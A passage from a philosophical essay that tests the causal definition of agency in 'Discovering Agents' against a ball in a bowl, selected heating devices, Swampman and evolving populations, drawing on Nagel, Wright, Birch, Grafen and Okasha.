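The same move removes the ball's terminal edge, since at each moment the ball follows the same law of motion in every bowl. But it would also rule out learning agents. A bandit program follows a fixed learning rule, and its policy changes only because it receives different rewards. Kenton and colleagues get the program's terminal edge by leaving out the first round's pick and reward and then merging the mechanisms of the two rounds. Modelling only where the ball comes to rest, and not its path there, is much the same simplification. They give no rule that allows this for the program but not for the ball.

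Equilibrium models do not fully settle the ball's case either. Mooij and colleagues require the system to have a single equilibrium that it reaches from every starting point, including after the interventions of interest. On a level floor the ball can rest anywhere, so its final position depends on where somebody released it. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) proves that structural causal models cannot, in general, completely describe dynamical systems at equilibrium, and introduces a broader kind of model that one can derive from a system's differential equations and initial conditions. The initial condition matters for the ball because a fixed release point keeps it in the same place on every level floor, just as a fixed order of preference keeps an indifferent agent from switching policies.

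Other systems never settle. For example, the current keeps rising and falling if somebody keeps alternating the two loads. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the equilibrium approach to such interventions by modelling the long-run pattern of change. The causal test has no counterpart, because it is applied to a policy only after the policy has stopped changing.

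### Assumption 4

The theorem of Kenton and colleagues does not rule out a mistake about the ball, because its guarantee against wrongly identifying variables as decisions depends on assumption 4, that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. Algorithm 1 may at first mark an arrow into some other variable's mechanism as terminal, and the proof uses assumption 4 to conclude that the cut check will remove the mark. The proof uses no property of passive systems, so the theorem assumes, rather than proves, that such systems never receive a terminal edge. Anyone who denies that the ball is an agent has to say that the assumption is false of the ball, at least when its height is in the graph.

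Kenton and colleagues defend assumption 4 as a weak form of the principle that causal mechanisms are independent of one another. The principle is plausible for a single law, such as the one relating altitude to air temperature, but less plausible for a settled state, which results from several laws acting together. The ball's resting place depends on both gravity and the shape of the bowl, so a "mechanism" that consists only of the resting place will change whenever the bowl does.

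This also affects a practical use that Kenton and colleagues suggest for their work. They warn that the many machine learning methods that rely on independent mechanisms can go wrong when agents helped to produce the data, and they hope Algorithm 1 can find where independence fails. It may do so, but such a failure is not by itself evidence of an agent, since it can also arise when an analyst replaces a feedback process with its end point.

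One could accept the result and call the ball a very simple agent. Bedau considers the equivalent response for goal-directedness and rejects it, partly because systems that tend towards an equilibrium are so common. He quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who conceded that a concept covering nearly all processes would not distinguish anything and be superfluous.

### Sommerhoff's and Nagel's exclusions

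Nagel defended the view that whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it is organised now, not on its history. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives two marks of such organisation. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances along the way. A ball in a bowl has both properties, and so does a pendulum that air resistance brings to rest.

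To exclude these cases, Nagel adopted a further condition from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). The variables that control a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. A simple pendulum fails this condition because the bob's distance from its resting place fixes the force that pulls it back. In a mammal, the kidneys and muscles together keep the blood at about 90 per cent water, and the rate at which the kidneys remove water from the blood is a separate variable from the rate at which the muscles release water into it.

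Bedau objects that slightly more complicated pendulums meet the condition too. If a pendulum's bob hangs from a rubber band, temperature changes its length independently of gravity. If the condition requires two independent *restoring* forces, a steel bob above a magnet has them, since both gravity and magnetism pull it back. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the mammal, whose kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water in the blood.

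Nagel might instead have meant that disturbances must be independent of the forces that correct them. Andrew Woodfield pointed out that this rules out the systems Nagel wanted to include, because a goal-directed system that works properly matches its corrections to the disturbances. Nagel replied that the matching doesn't count against independence if the system's own organisation produces it. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the match comes only from the connection between them.

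Bedau answers by imagining the bowl shattered. Nothing would then push the marble back after a disturbance, so the match between disturbance and correction depends on the bowl's structure, just as the engine's depends on the governor. A marble in an intact bowl therefore meets Nagel's revised condition. The level floor in the second look at the ball also removes the structure that made the ball return. In both cases the object stops returning, as a system with a goal would if the structure behind its corrections were removed.

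The condition also depends on current knowledge of physics. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, explains that Nagel counted variables as independent if no *known* law of nature determines one from the other. A new discovery could therefore change which systems count as goal-directed. Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel noted that scholars before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each was heading for its natural place.

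Making a passive system more complex does not seem to give it a goal. Bedau imagines hanging one pendulum from another in a chamber free of gravity, and making the length of a rubber band depend on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection between disturbance and correction becomes very indirect, but the contraption still has no goal. He concludes that a system has a goal only if its behaviour is of value to something, and that this condition is not structural.

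Tugby finds a similar difficulty with definitions of goal-directedness based on what a system *would* do in other circumstances. Such definitions are hard to state without admitting counterexamples or becoming circular or trivial. The causal test is a definition of this kind. Assumption 4 protects it from counterexamples but makes it somewhat circular, because checking the assumption for a given system requires already knowing which of its variables are decisions.

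## Is a selected controller an agent by itself, or only together with what made it?

The ball can pass the causal test if its height is in the graph, because its resting place moves when somebody reshapes the bowl. A single heating device with policy A, in use after selection is over, fails the test. Suppose somebody permanently rewires its switch so that "on" cools. The device still turns the switch on when the room is cold, making it colder, and off when the room is hot, leaving it hot. Its chance of surviving each round falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but its policy stays the same however long the experimenter waits. The graph therefore has no arrow from the later temperature's mechanism to the policy, and the algorithms find no decision.

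The device's behaviour will still change, though. Suppose half of all rounds started cold before the rewiring, and nine in ten start cold afterwards because the device now keeps the room cold. The switch will then be on in 90 per cent of rounds instead of 50. The device is following the same rule in a room that is cold more often, although someone who recorded only the switch position might think it had adapted. A controller reacts if its output depends on what it senses, but it changes its policy only if it comes to respond differently to the same reading.

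This distinction is harder to draw for a device with a second sensor that detects how the switch is wired. The device might have fixed instructions to follow policy A if "on" warms and policy B if "on" cools. Its rule from temperature to switch position changes with the wiring if the graph has no node for the second sensor's reading, but if that node is included, the device follows one larger rule that never changes.

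### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater somebody has altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat won't adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

"Discovering Agents" applies its causal test of agency to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Most trained programs would pursue a different policy only if somebody retrained them in a different environment. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the learned policy generally does not, because it is frozen once training ends. Humans count as agents by themselves, because they usually change what they do when they find out that their actions have different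 effects, and it is easy to tell them.

Kenton and colleagues regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, even though having to consider where a system came from may seem inconvenient. This matters for safety because a frozen network can keep producing the outcome that its training rewarded. An analyst who knew only that the network was not an agent by itself could not explain why its rule suits that outcome so well.

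Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more recent definition, which places the adaptation inside the trained system. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they define an agent as a "policy oracle", a map that gives a policy for every possible shift in the environment. Training produces the agent and is not part of it. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, and learns during use that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable agent then estimates the wind from the other measurements or from the usual wind, instead of repeating the gauge's reading.

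This definition does not exclude the thermostat, because a map can give the same policy for every shift. The thermostat lacks a further property that Friedl and colleagues call robust capability, which requires the policy to be optimal under every shift.

### Reflexes, ants and "proper agents"

Ryan Carey, whom Kenton and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, raised harder cases in the LessWrong discussion. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy at all, and whether an ant that joins a battle does so because it represents a wish to protect its queen. If it does, how accurate must its beliefs about the battle be? Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right or wrong answers.

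Tom Everitt replied that evolution would have given people different reflexes in a different world, so a reflex expresses a decision by evolution. On this view, the reflex and the ant both inherit their agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. Whether evolution itself can count as an agent is a separate question.

Everitt's reply covers only part of what the definition requires. A reflex could differ in another world for many reasons, such as slower nerves. To pass the test, the reflex must depend on its own effects. Pulling a hand away from a flame prevents burns, and if it had always made them worse, a different reflex would presumably have evolved. The cut check also requires that, if moving the hand had never affected anything, the reflex would have been the same however harmful burns were. Both claims are plausible, but nobody can rerun human evolution to check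 them.

Everitt also suggested looking for "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than merely inheriting agency from evolution, design or training. He thought an ant probably would not quite qualify but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these thoughts half-developed.

Roman Leventov objected to the idea of inherited agency in his comment on the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues. He wrote that most readers have a strong intuition that agents are physical systems. He suspected that most would find it highly counterintuitive to treat a thing and its history as a single object extended in time, as some approaches to ontology do. He also found the phrase "learnt policy" ambiguous, because it could mean an abstract description of behaviour or a physical record of that description on a storage device. Neither seems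 to be an agent, and he preferred to use "agent" for the physical object that acts on the policy.

The objection is especially strong for the reflex. Its history consists largely of dead ancestors, who can't respond to anything now. Any two people also share most of this history, so the agent made up of one person's reflex and its history would overlap almost entirely with the agent made up of the other's.

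One could reply that the definition applies to variables in a graph, not to objects. Calling the thermostat an agent "with its creation process" would then mean only that a terminal edge appears when the experimenter's changes begin early enough to affect the design. This avoids treating the thermostat and its creation process as one strange object, but it leaves open which physical thing is the agent, and an analyst worried about a dangerous system may need to know that.

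### Changes during and after making

The existing definitions can make Everitt's idea of a proper agent more precise. In the bandit example, Kenton and colleagues merge the reward mechanisms of the two rounds, so any intervention changes both. Keeping the mechanisms separate allows two experiments. In the first, the experimenter makes a change while selection, training or design is producing the controller, then reverses it once the controller is finished. In the second, the experimenter makes a lasting change only after the controller has been produced under the original conditions.

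The table below compares a frozen device with a learning device. The frozen device is a typical survivor of several rounds of selection. The learning device tries both policies during use and keeps the one that leads to milder temperatures. Each number is the chance that a device survives a round once its policy has settled.

| Wiring during making | Wiring during use | Frozen device | Learning device |
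|---|---|---|---|
| "On" warms | "On" warms | Policy A, 0.9 | Policy A, 0.9 |
| "On" cools | "On" warms | Policy B, 0.1 | Policy A, 0.9 |
| "On" warms | "On" cools | Policy A, 0.1 | Policy B, 0.9 |
| "On" cools | "On" cools | Policy B, 0.9 | Policy B, 0.9 |

Intervening on the merged mechanism lets us compare only the top and bottom rows, where the two devices behave identically. They differ in the middle rows, where the frozen device's policy suits the wiring present during selection and the learning device's policy suits its current wiring.

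Each experiment needs its own cut check, because a change during making might alter the policy simply by damaging the sensors. After making, the experimenter disconnects the learning device's switch. Both policies then lead to the same temperatures, so further changes to the temperature should not affect which policy the device keeps.

Selection may have shaped the learning device's policy, although the table might suggest otherwise. The device learns the wiring for itself, but selection may have determined which temperatures it seeks. If extreme temperatures had helped devices survive, selection would have favoured learners that keep whichever policy leads to more extreme temperatures. With the original wiring, such a learner would settle on policy B. A selected learner's policy can therefore respond both to an early change in what survival requires and to a later change in how to achieve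 it.

Four patterns are possible, depending on whether the policy responds to any change made while the system is being made and whether it responds to any change made afterwards. Only responses that pass the cut check count. The rock has no policy, so we look at whether its size responds.

| Responds to a change during making | Responds to a change afterwards | Example | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
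| No | No | Rock that happens to fit the pipe | No |
| Yes | No | Spinal reflex, thermostat, device with policy A | Only together with what made it |
| Yes | Yes | Evolved animal that is still learning | By itself, and also together with what made it |
| No | Yes | Learner that came together by chance | By itself |

Everitt's proper agents are the systems that respond to a change after it happens. The learner that came together by chance shows that such an agent need not have been produced by a selecting process. To predict how a controller will cope with a new change, an observer needs only the answer in the second column. The first column helps explain why the controller suited its surroundings to begin with. The reflex and the rock differ only in the first column, since neither will adapt now.

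Whether a controller is an agent by itself can depend on when its making ends. A thermostat is finished when it leaves the factory, and a trained network is finished when its training stops. An animal may have no such moment. In the repeated version of the mouse example, the mouse learned for 200 episodes and then always went the same way. If its making ended at birth, it was an agent by itself while it was learning. If its making included the 200 episodes, the learning was part of what made it, and the finished mouse was a frozen controller.

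### Speed of adaptation

MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's classification of creatures by how they adapt. Darwinian creatures adapt by evolution, Skinnerian creatures by experience, Popperian creatures by planning and Gregorian creatures by learning from others. MacDermott and colleagues think language models are probably Gregorian, because they learned a great deal from humans in training and users can teach them things in a prompt. Like the reflex, an individual Darwinian creature can't adapt to changes that happen after it is made. The other three kinds can, but they differ in how quickly they adapt and how many resources they need.

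In the running example, suppose somebody rewires the switch of a device that has been following policy A. A Darwinian device keeps policy A and survives the next three rounds with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. A Skinnerian device that changes to policy B after one bad round survives them with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. A Popperian device that learns of the rewiring beforehand can work out that policy B is now better, so it survives them with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, the same as if nobody had touched the switch.

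MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring speed with mechanism interventions on different timescales, such as those of evolution and of a human life. They would measure an adaptation's effectiveness by comparing the agent's performance with and without the intervention. They also distinguish robustness, an agent's ability to adapt to changes in its environment, from retargetability, its ability to adapt to changes in its utility.

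The speed of adaptation does not show where it takes place, so this approach could miss a difference between the reflex and the learner if it treats evolution as just a very slow way of learning. A population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug within days, although no single bacterium need have changed its response, while a person may need years to lose a habit. A measurement of speed therefore has to specify whether the policy belongs to one individual or to a line of descendants.

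### Wright's account and an accidental thermostat

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account of purpose that also depends on how behaviour came about. On his account, a system does B for the sake of G if two conditions hold:

- B tends to bring about G.
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998) defends a version of this account, which he links to Charles Taylor as well as Wright. He describes it as an account of higher-order causation, in which the cause of behaviour B is itself a causal fact, that B leads to G. An arrow from a consequence's mechanism to a policy expresses much the same idea, and the cut check gives "because" an experimental meaning.

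With the original wiring, the device with policy A meets both of Wright's conditions. Turning the switch on in a cold room warms the room, and the device has survived with this rule because the rule warmed cold rooms. The purpose belongs to the device's own behaviour, even though it comes from the device's history. Wright's account therefore offers a way round Leventov's objection, because it doesn't require treating the device and its history as one object.

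If the switch is rewired so that turning it on no longer tends to warm the room, Wright's first condition fails and the behaviour loses its purpose, even though the device's rule has not changed. A defender of Wright could reply that the relevant tendency is the one the behaviour had during selection. The rewiring does not change the causal verdict on the device together with its history, because that verdict depends on which policy would have resulted if the wiring had been different from the start.

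Nissen (2022), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that intentional human action has the kind of explanation by consequences that Wright's account requires. The case of a patient who takes a useless remedy to get well supports this. The remedy doesn't tend to cure anything, so the explanation for taking it is the patient's belief that it does. The causal test can allow for mistaken beliefs because it depends on what the patient would do if suitably informed. Nissen also argues that Wright does not remove the threat of reverse causation, in which a later effect would have to cause an earlier action. This is less of a worry for selected controllers, because the effects of earlier actions explain a device's rule.

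Suppose that stray parts in a scrapyard fall together by chance into an exact copy of the device with policy A. The copy warms cold rooms as well as the original does, and it also survives each round with probability 0.9. But the copy's rule isn't there because of what the rule does, so the copy fails Wright's second condition. It also fails the causal test when its history is included, because the same parts would have fallen together in the same way if "on" had cooled from the start. The copy therefore belongs with the rock and the original with the reflex, even though the two are physically identical.

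Philosophers have discussed a more extreme duplicate when debating teleosemantics, the view that what a mental state represents depends on the purposes that evolution or learning gave it. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance after lightning strikes a swamp. If purposes come only from a history of evolution and learning, Swampman's mental states have none. Teleosemantics then implies that they represent nothing, or that he has no mental states at all, except perhaps experiences. In the author's informal survey of colleagues, this was the most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

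The causal test avoids this result for Swampman because he can learn and plan. If somebody tells him that his actions now have different effects, he will act differently, so he is an agent by himself from the start, whatever his history. History affects the verdict only for controllers that cannot adapt now, such as the thermostat's accidental copy. The intuition that history should not matter is probably weaker for these controllers, since few people have firm views about what a thermostat wants.

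The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* defends a version of teleosemantics in which Swampman's thoughts have meaning. They can still be understood as optimised to match the world, just as a chess grandmaster's moves can be explained by the desire to win. By the same reasoning, the accidental thermostat could aim at a mild temperature. But the rock's size suits the pipe just as well, so this approach needs a further reason to deny that the rock aims to block the pipe.

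Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, argues that Swampman is not even the start of an objection to teleosemantics. He presents teleosemantics as a scientific reduction of representation, like the chemical account of what water is, so it need not match intuitions about every imaginable case. The causal definition would be harder to defend this way, because Kenton and colleagues support it partly with thought experiments, including the one about the rock.

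The accidental copy could also acquire a relevant history later. Suppose somebody finds it and keeps it because it warms the room. If "on" had cooled the room, they would have thrown it away. The copy's rule still arose by accident, but whether the copy is kept now depends on what the rule does.

### Behaviour that selection has already settled

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* rejects the idea that an organism can get its agency from selection. The paper treats an agent as something that causes its own behaviour. It argues that if natural selection shaped an organism's behaviour, selection is the true cause of that behaviour, and the organism doesn't cause it any more than a robot lawnmower causes its own mowing.

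In the argument, an organism's behaviour is a function of all its sensory inputs, B = *f*(Γ), and *f* is its policy. Selection explains why the organism has this particular *f*, and so has in effect determined in advance what the organism will do. The paper builds on a 1961 comparison by the biologist Ernst Mayr, who said a migrating bird acts purposefully because it has been "programmed" to. It also argues that biology should adopt a concept of agency only if the concept explains something that selection cannot.

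This view and the causal test both imply that a reflex is not an agent by itself, but they can give different results for learners. A learning rule is also a function, which maps everything the organism has sensed so far to what it does next, and selection may have shaped it. The paper's answer is that selection cannot have shaped a response to circumstances that never arose before. By that standard, whether a device that adapts to rewiring is an agent could depend on whether earlier devices faced rewiring, while the causal test requires only that the device adapts.

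The lawnmower comparison is unconvincing as an argument about causes. Changing the device's rule by hand would change what it does with the switch, and so would changing the selection that produced the rule. On Woodward's account, the rule and the selection are therefore both causes. The comparison works better as a claim that a system that merely carries out a rule has not made its own choice.

The paper also argues that some behaviour cannot be reduced to a set of commands. It cites a 1999 result by Madani and colleagues about decisions made with incomplete information, and takes this to mean that no algorithm fully determines how an organism in such a situation will behave. But the result is about finding good policies, which no algorithm can do in every case. An organism that follows a good-enough policy could still be carrying out a set of commands that selection produced.

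The paper proposes that agency consists in deliberation. An organism deliberates when its inherited goals do not determine what to do, and it has to weigh several courses of action and choose one. The paper calls this symmetry breaking and applies the idea to mate choice and to how the bacterium *E. coli* moves in response to chemicals.

The causal test looks for agency almost in the opposite place, in changes of policy when the options lead to different outcomes. Its theorem assumes that agents break ties between equally good options in a fixed order, so an experimenter looking for deliberation would have to study the ties themselves. That could be difficult because, by the paper's own account, individual choices of this kind can look like noise, and a device that tossed a coin to break ties would look much the same.

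## Does natural selection itself count as an agent?

A device with policy A counts as an agent only together with the process that made it, which in the running example was selection in a population. If Everitt is right that a reflex expresses a decision by evolution, the population should pass the causal test by itself, even though no device in it does.

### A population that mutates

A population can keep changing only if its copying is imperfect. Suppose each survivor of a round leaves 20 copies and then wears out. One copy in a hundred has the other policy, and random breakages bring the total back to 2,000.

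Let *p* be the share of devices with policy A. While "on" warms, A's share among the survivors is 0.9*p* / (0.1 + 0.8*p*). After copying errors in both directions, A's share in the next generation is

*p*′ = 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.9*p* / (0.1 + 0.8*p*).

The share stops changing when *p*′ = *p*, which requires 0.8*p*² − 0.79*p* − 0.001 = 0. The positive solution is about 0.989. At that point selection removes B devices as fast as copying errors produce them.

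This mix is the population's policy. A device picked at random turns the switch on in a cold room with probability 98.9 per cent and in a hot room with probability 1.1 per cent. If somebody now rewires every switch so that "on" cools, the mix changes quickly:

| Generations after rewiring | Share with policy B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 3 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 97.7% |
| Eventually | 98.9% |

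For the cut check, the experimenter makes the later temperature independent of the switch, so all devices have the same chance of surviving. Only copying errors then affect the mix, which follows *p*′ = 0.01 + 0.98*p* and drifts towards 50 per cent. This large change is not a response to consequences, because the mix goes to 50 per cent whatever temperatures the devices need to survive and however many copies the survivors leave. The population therefore passes the check.

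Natural selection has no node of its own in this graph. It is how the mix responds, just as learning is how the mouse's policy responds. If anything here is an agent, the evolving population is a better candidate than natural selection.

### Offspring as the utility

The ordinary variables form a chain in which the switch affects the later temperature, which affects survival, which affects the number of copies. The mix responds to the mechanisms of the last three variables, and we can use the first condition for a terminal edge to tell which of the three is an end and which are only means.

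If a lottery decides which devices survive, rewiring the switch no longer affects the mix of devices, so temperature is only a means. To test survival, the experimenter can keep a plan of every device and build 20 copies of each, including those that did not survive. Survival then has no effect on the mix, so it is also only a means.

By contrast, the algorithms label the number of copies the utility. Suppose the experimenter leaves the original wiring alone but uses the stored plans to copy only the devices that perished. In each round 10 per cent of A devices and 90 per cent of B devices perish, so B takes over exactly as in the table, although B devices are still much worse at surviving. The number of copies has no effects in the graph, so nothing needs removing for the first condition. Kenton and colleagues note that when a utility is missing, the variables that directly cause it take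 its place, so in a graph without the number of copies, the algorithms would label survival the utility.

The average number of copies per device depends on when the experimenter counts them. Before the random breakages, an A device leaves 18 copies on average and a B device leaves 2. After the breakages, the average over the whole population is always one, because 2,000 devices replace 2,000. An agent that wanted to maximise that average would have no reason to prefer one policy over another. The mix of devices changes because some leave more copies than others, even though the population average stays the same.

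### Variation, chance and inheritance

A population without variation cannot respond when the switch is rewired. If copying is exact and the two policies start out equally common, the B devices have probably died out after five rounds. If the switch is rewired after two rounds, B takes over, but if it is rewired after ten, only A devices are left. Each then survives with probability 0.1, and the population stays all A.

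Very rare copying errors restore the response but delay it. With one error in a million copies, a population of 2,000 produces a B device about once in 500 generations. If that device survives, its descendants become the majority about four generations later. An experimenter who stopped after 100 generations would probably conclude that the population was not an agent.

Chance causes a different problem. Under the cut, and without copying errors, random survival and breakages eventually make the population all A or all B. Two runs with the same wiring can therefore end differently, which violates the assumption that agents settle ties in a fixed order. The experimenter can get round this by doing many runs. If A and B start in equal numbers, about half the runs will end with A under either wiring.

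Best response, the assumption that an agent's policy is always the best available, is harder to defend. Even in the settled population, 1.1 per cent of devices have the wrong policy, and the shortfall can be much larger. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* starts from Sewall Wright's picture of a landscape in which height stands for average fitness (roughly, success at leaving offspring) and selection drives a population uphill. A population can get stuck on a low peak. If a better heating device needed two new parts, and having only one of them halved a device's chance of survival, selection would usually remove devices with one new part before the second appeared.

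Inheritance can also keep most individuals from having the best available trait. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause serious disease. If, for example, the chance of survival is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one and 0.2 with two, and mating is random, the gene settles at a frequency of one in nine. About 20 per cent of newborns then have one copy, the best combination, while 79 per cent have none and 1 per cent have two. Selection cannot give everyone the best combination, because parents with one copy each also have children with none or two.

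Average survival in this example is still as high as it can be under random mating. Birch explains that this holds for models with a single gene, random mating and fixed chances of survival, but not in general. In Moran's two-gene model from 1964, average fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any fitness peak. Parents don't pass on whole combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm its offspring.

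### A shared battery

Average fitness can also fall when an individual's success depends on what the others do, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Suppose the heating devices share a battery. Ordinary devices follow policy A, while greedy ones run their heaters longer in the cold. This makes a greedy device safer but drains the battery for everyone. If *g* is the share of greedy devices, the chances of survival are

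- 0.9 − 0.5*g* for an ordinary device;
- 1 − 0.5*g* for a greedy device.

A greedy device is always 0.1 better off than an ordinary one in the same population, so greedy devices spread. With 1 per cent copying errors, the population settles at about 95 per cent greedy. Average survival falls from 0.9, when every device is ordinary, to about 0.52.

The population still passes the causal test. If the experimenter permanently alters the heaters so that a device loses 0.1 by running them longer instead of gaining 0.1, the greedy share falls to about 8 per cent. If survival no longer depends on the devices' behaviour, the greedy share goes to 50 per cent whatever else the experimenter changes. The algorithms therefore label heater use as a decision and the number of copies as its utility.

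But the population does not maximise the average number of copies, which has fallen from 18 per device to about 10. If a weaker battery makes greed more harmful, so that both chances of survival fall by 0.8*g* instead of 0.5*g*, an agent that cared about the average would have even more reason to avoid greed. But the greedy share rises from 95 to 98 per cent, because a fixed advantage of 0.1 matters more when everyone's chances are low. Average survival drops to about 0.22. We can't say that the population prefers fewer copies either, since it moved towards more after the rewiring in the first example.

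The devices are better described as being at a Nash equilibrium, where each plays a best response to the others. Greed is each device's best response because it improves that device's own chances whatever the others do. Birch points out that individuals at such an equilibrium maximise their fitness in a meaningful sense, even if average fitness is far below its maximum. In the sickle-cell example, average fitness is at its maximum but most individuals' fitness is not. Neither the population nor the individual is therefore the maximiser in every case.

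On the modern reading that Birch explains, Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection" describes what would happen if the average effect of each gene on fitness stayed the same, so it does not guarantee that the population improves. Suppose half the devices in the battery example are greedy at the start, and there are no copying errors. Ordinary devices survive with probability 0.65 and greedy ones with probability 0.75, so the average is 0.70. After one round, the greedy share is 53.6 per cent. If the two probabilities had stayed the same, the average would have risen by the variance in survival divided by its mean, which is 0.0025 / 0.70, or about 0.0036. But the extra drain from the larger greedy share lowers every device's chance of survival by about 0.0179, so the average falls by 0.0143.

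Selection seems responsible for the drain as well as the rise, since the drain got worse only because selection made greedy devices more common. Birch rejects crediting selection only with the rise and attributing the drain to a change in the environment, because selection also causes such changes by altering how common each gene is.

Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, goes further and doubts that frequency-dependent selection maximises anything closely related to fitness. By contrast, *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* finds that one can still define a quantity that individuals act as if they were maximising, but that it coincides with fitness only if the effects of their traits add up. They do in the battery example, where a device's own greed adds 0.1 to its chances and the others' greed subtracts from them. In more complicated cases the quantity still exists, but it would be odd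 to call it the organisms' goal.

### Grafen's links between selection and optimisation

Alan Grafen's "Formal Darwinism" is the most developed case for treating selection as a form of optimisation. *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008) connects the Price equation, which describes how the frequency of a gene changes from one generation to the next, to an optimisation programme, which is a problem of the form "find the trait in this set that gives the highest fitness".

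In the running example, the Price equation is

average copies × change in A's share = covariance + copying errors,

where the covariance measures how strongly having policy A goes with leaving more copies. With equal numbers of A and B, the average is 10 copies and the covariance is 4, so selection raises A's share by 0.4, from 50 to 90 per cent. Copying errors then reduce it to 89.2 per cent. Grafen leaves mutation out, on the grounds that a realistically small rate would probably change little.

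Grafen proves that every individual has the best available trait if and only if no gene is expected to change in frequency and no other available trait would spread if it appeared. The population that ran out of variation shows why both conditions are needed. After the rewiring, its mix is constant, but it isn't at an optimum because B would spread if it appeared.

Grafen considers falling average fitness irrelevant because, when biologists say that selection optimises, they mean that an individual's traits suit its situation, and a population average is not a trait of any individual. Grafen's later paper *The formal darwinism project in outline* similarly denies that fitness maximisation means that some quantity rises as a system changes. This is a fair reply to critics who cite only the average. However, the simple model in the 2008 paper leaves out interactions between individuals, so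 its proofs do not cover the shared battery.

Even where the proofs apply, they support an analogy between an *organism* and an optimising agent. They do not show that selection is trying to produce optimal organisms, or that an evolving population has a goal.

### Selection and its products

According to Wilson's review of Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks biologists are often justified in treating evolved organisms as if they were agents with goals. He thinks treating natural selection itself that way often goes too far and causes confusion. Okasha also concludes that theory alone cannot establish that selection maximises fitness, so biologists need evidence about particular traits.

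Okasha requires an agent to have unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal. Organisms usually meet this condition, but not always. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of cells that supply energy) stop the plant producing pollen. Mitochondrial genes are usually passed on through seeds, not pollen, so they can spread this way at the expense of the plant's other genes. Selection has no single aim here because the two sets of genes are inherited differently. Wilson objects that people also have conflicting aims and are still agents, so unity is probably a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by treating coherence, the similarity of the goals behind different decisions, as one of several dimensions of agency. An evolving population can adapt well and still have little coherence.

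Gardner (2019), replying to Okasha, argues that treating something as an agent is worthwhile in science if it leads to testable hypotheses. By that standard, the population is a poor choice of agent in the examples above. Treating it as an agent that wants as many copies as possible correctly predicts the response to the rewiring, but wrongly predicts that greed will stay rare. Treating each device as if it wanted to leave as many copies as possible predicts both outcomes correctly. This is a useful fiction, since a device with a fixed rule doesn't make choices.

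### Foresight

A more familiar objection is that selection cannot look ahead. A firm that learned next year's prices could prepare for them, but a population responds to a change only after some of its members have died or failed to reproduce.

If the wiring alternates, so that "on" warms in one generation and cools in the next, the population eventually settles into a cycle. In each generation, selection has just favoured the wrong policy for the coming round, so only about 25 per cent of devices have the right one. Average survival is about 0.30, compared with 0.5 for devices that ignored their sensors and tossed a coin. A system that anticipated the pattern could reach 0.9.

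The lack of foresight does not make the population fail the causal test, because the test concerns lasting changes and is applied to policies after they have settled. A learner that repeats whatever worked last time would make the same mistake as the population. The test also does not require a representation of the future, so anyone who thinks an agent must have one needs a stricter definition of agency.

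Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, deny that evolution can have agency. They are responding to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, who in 2024 criticised reinforcement learning for describing environments in more detail than agents, treating learning as a search for a final solution, and equating having a goal with maximising a single reward. Hamidi and Deacon ask where rewards come from. An engineer supplies them to a program. In an animal, they may come from the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature within safe limits, and those limits come from evolution. Hamidi and Deacon argue that the explanation cannot end with evolution, because evolution has no purposes.

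Hamidi and Deacon say in one sentence that evolution has no purposes, citing Dawkins and Gould. This will not persuade someone who accepts the causal test, since whether evolution has purposes is what is in dispute. Their longer argument is that evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it cannot explain how such things arose. The running example also leaves this unexplained, because it assumes that devices can copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon look for the simplest agent in chemistry instead. In their model, one process produces catalysts and another builds a container around them, and each process keeps the other going. Such a system acts on its own behalf because its activity preserves the conditions for its own existence. The causal test differs because it does not require a system to maintain itself.

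They also doubt that evolution as a whole optimises anything. It produces organisms suited to different ways of life, such as grass and grasshoppers, and no single scale ranks one above the other. It also includes chance changes and periods of weak selection. The battery and sickle-cell gene examples raise a similar problem, because no single quantity describes what selection is for.

### Organisms as executors of adaptations

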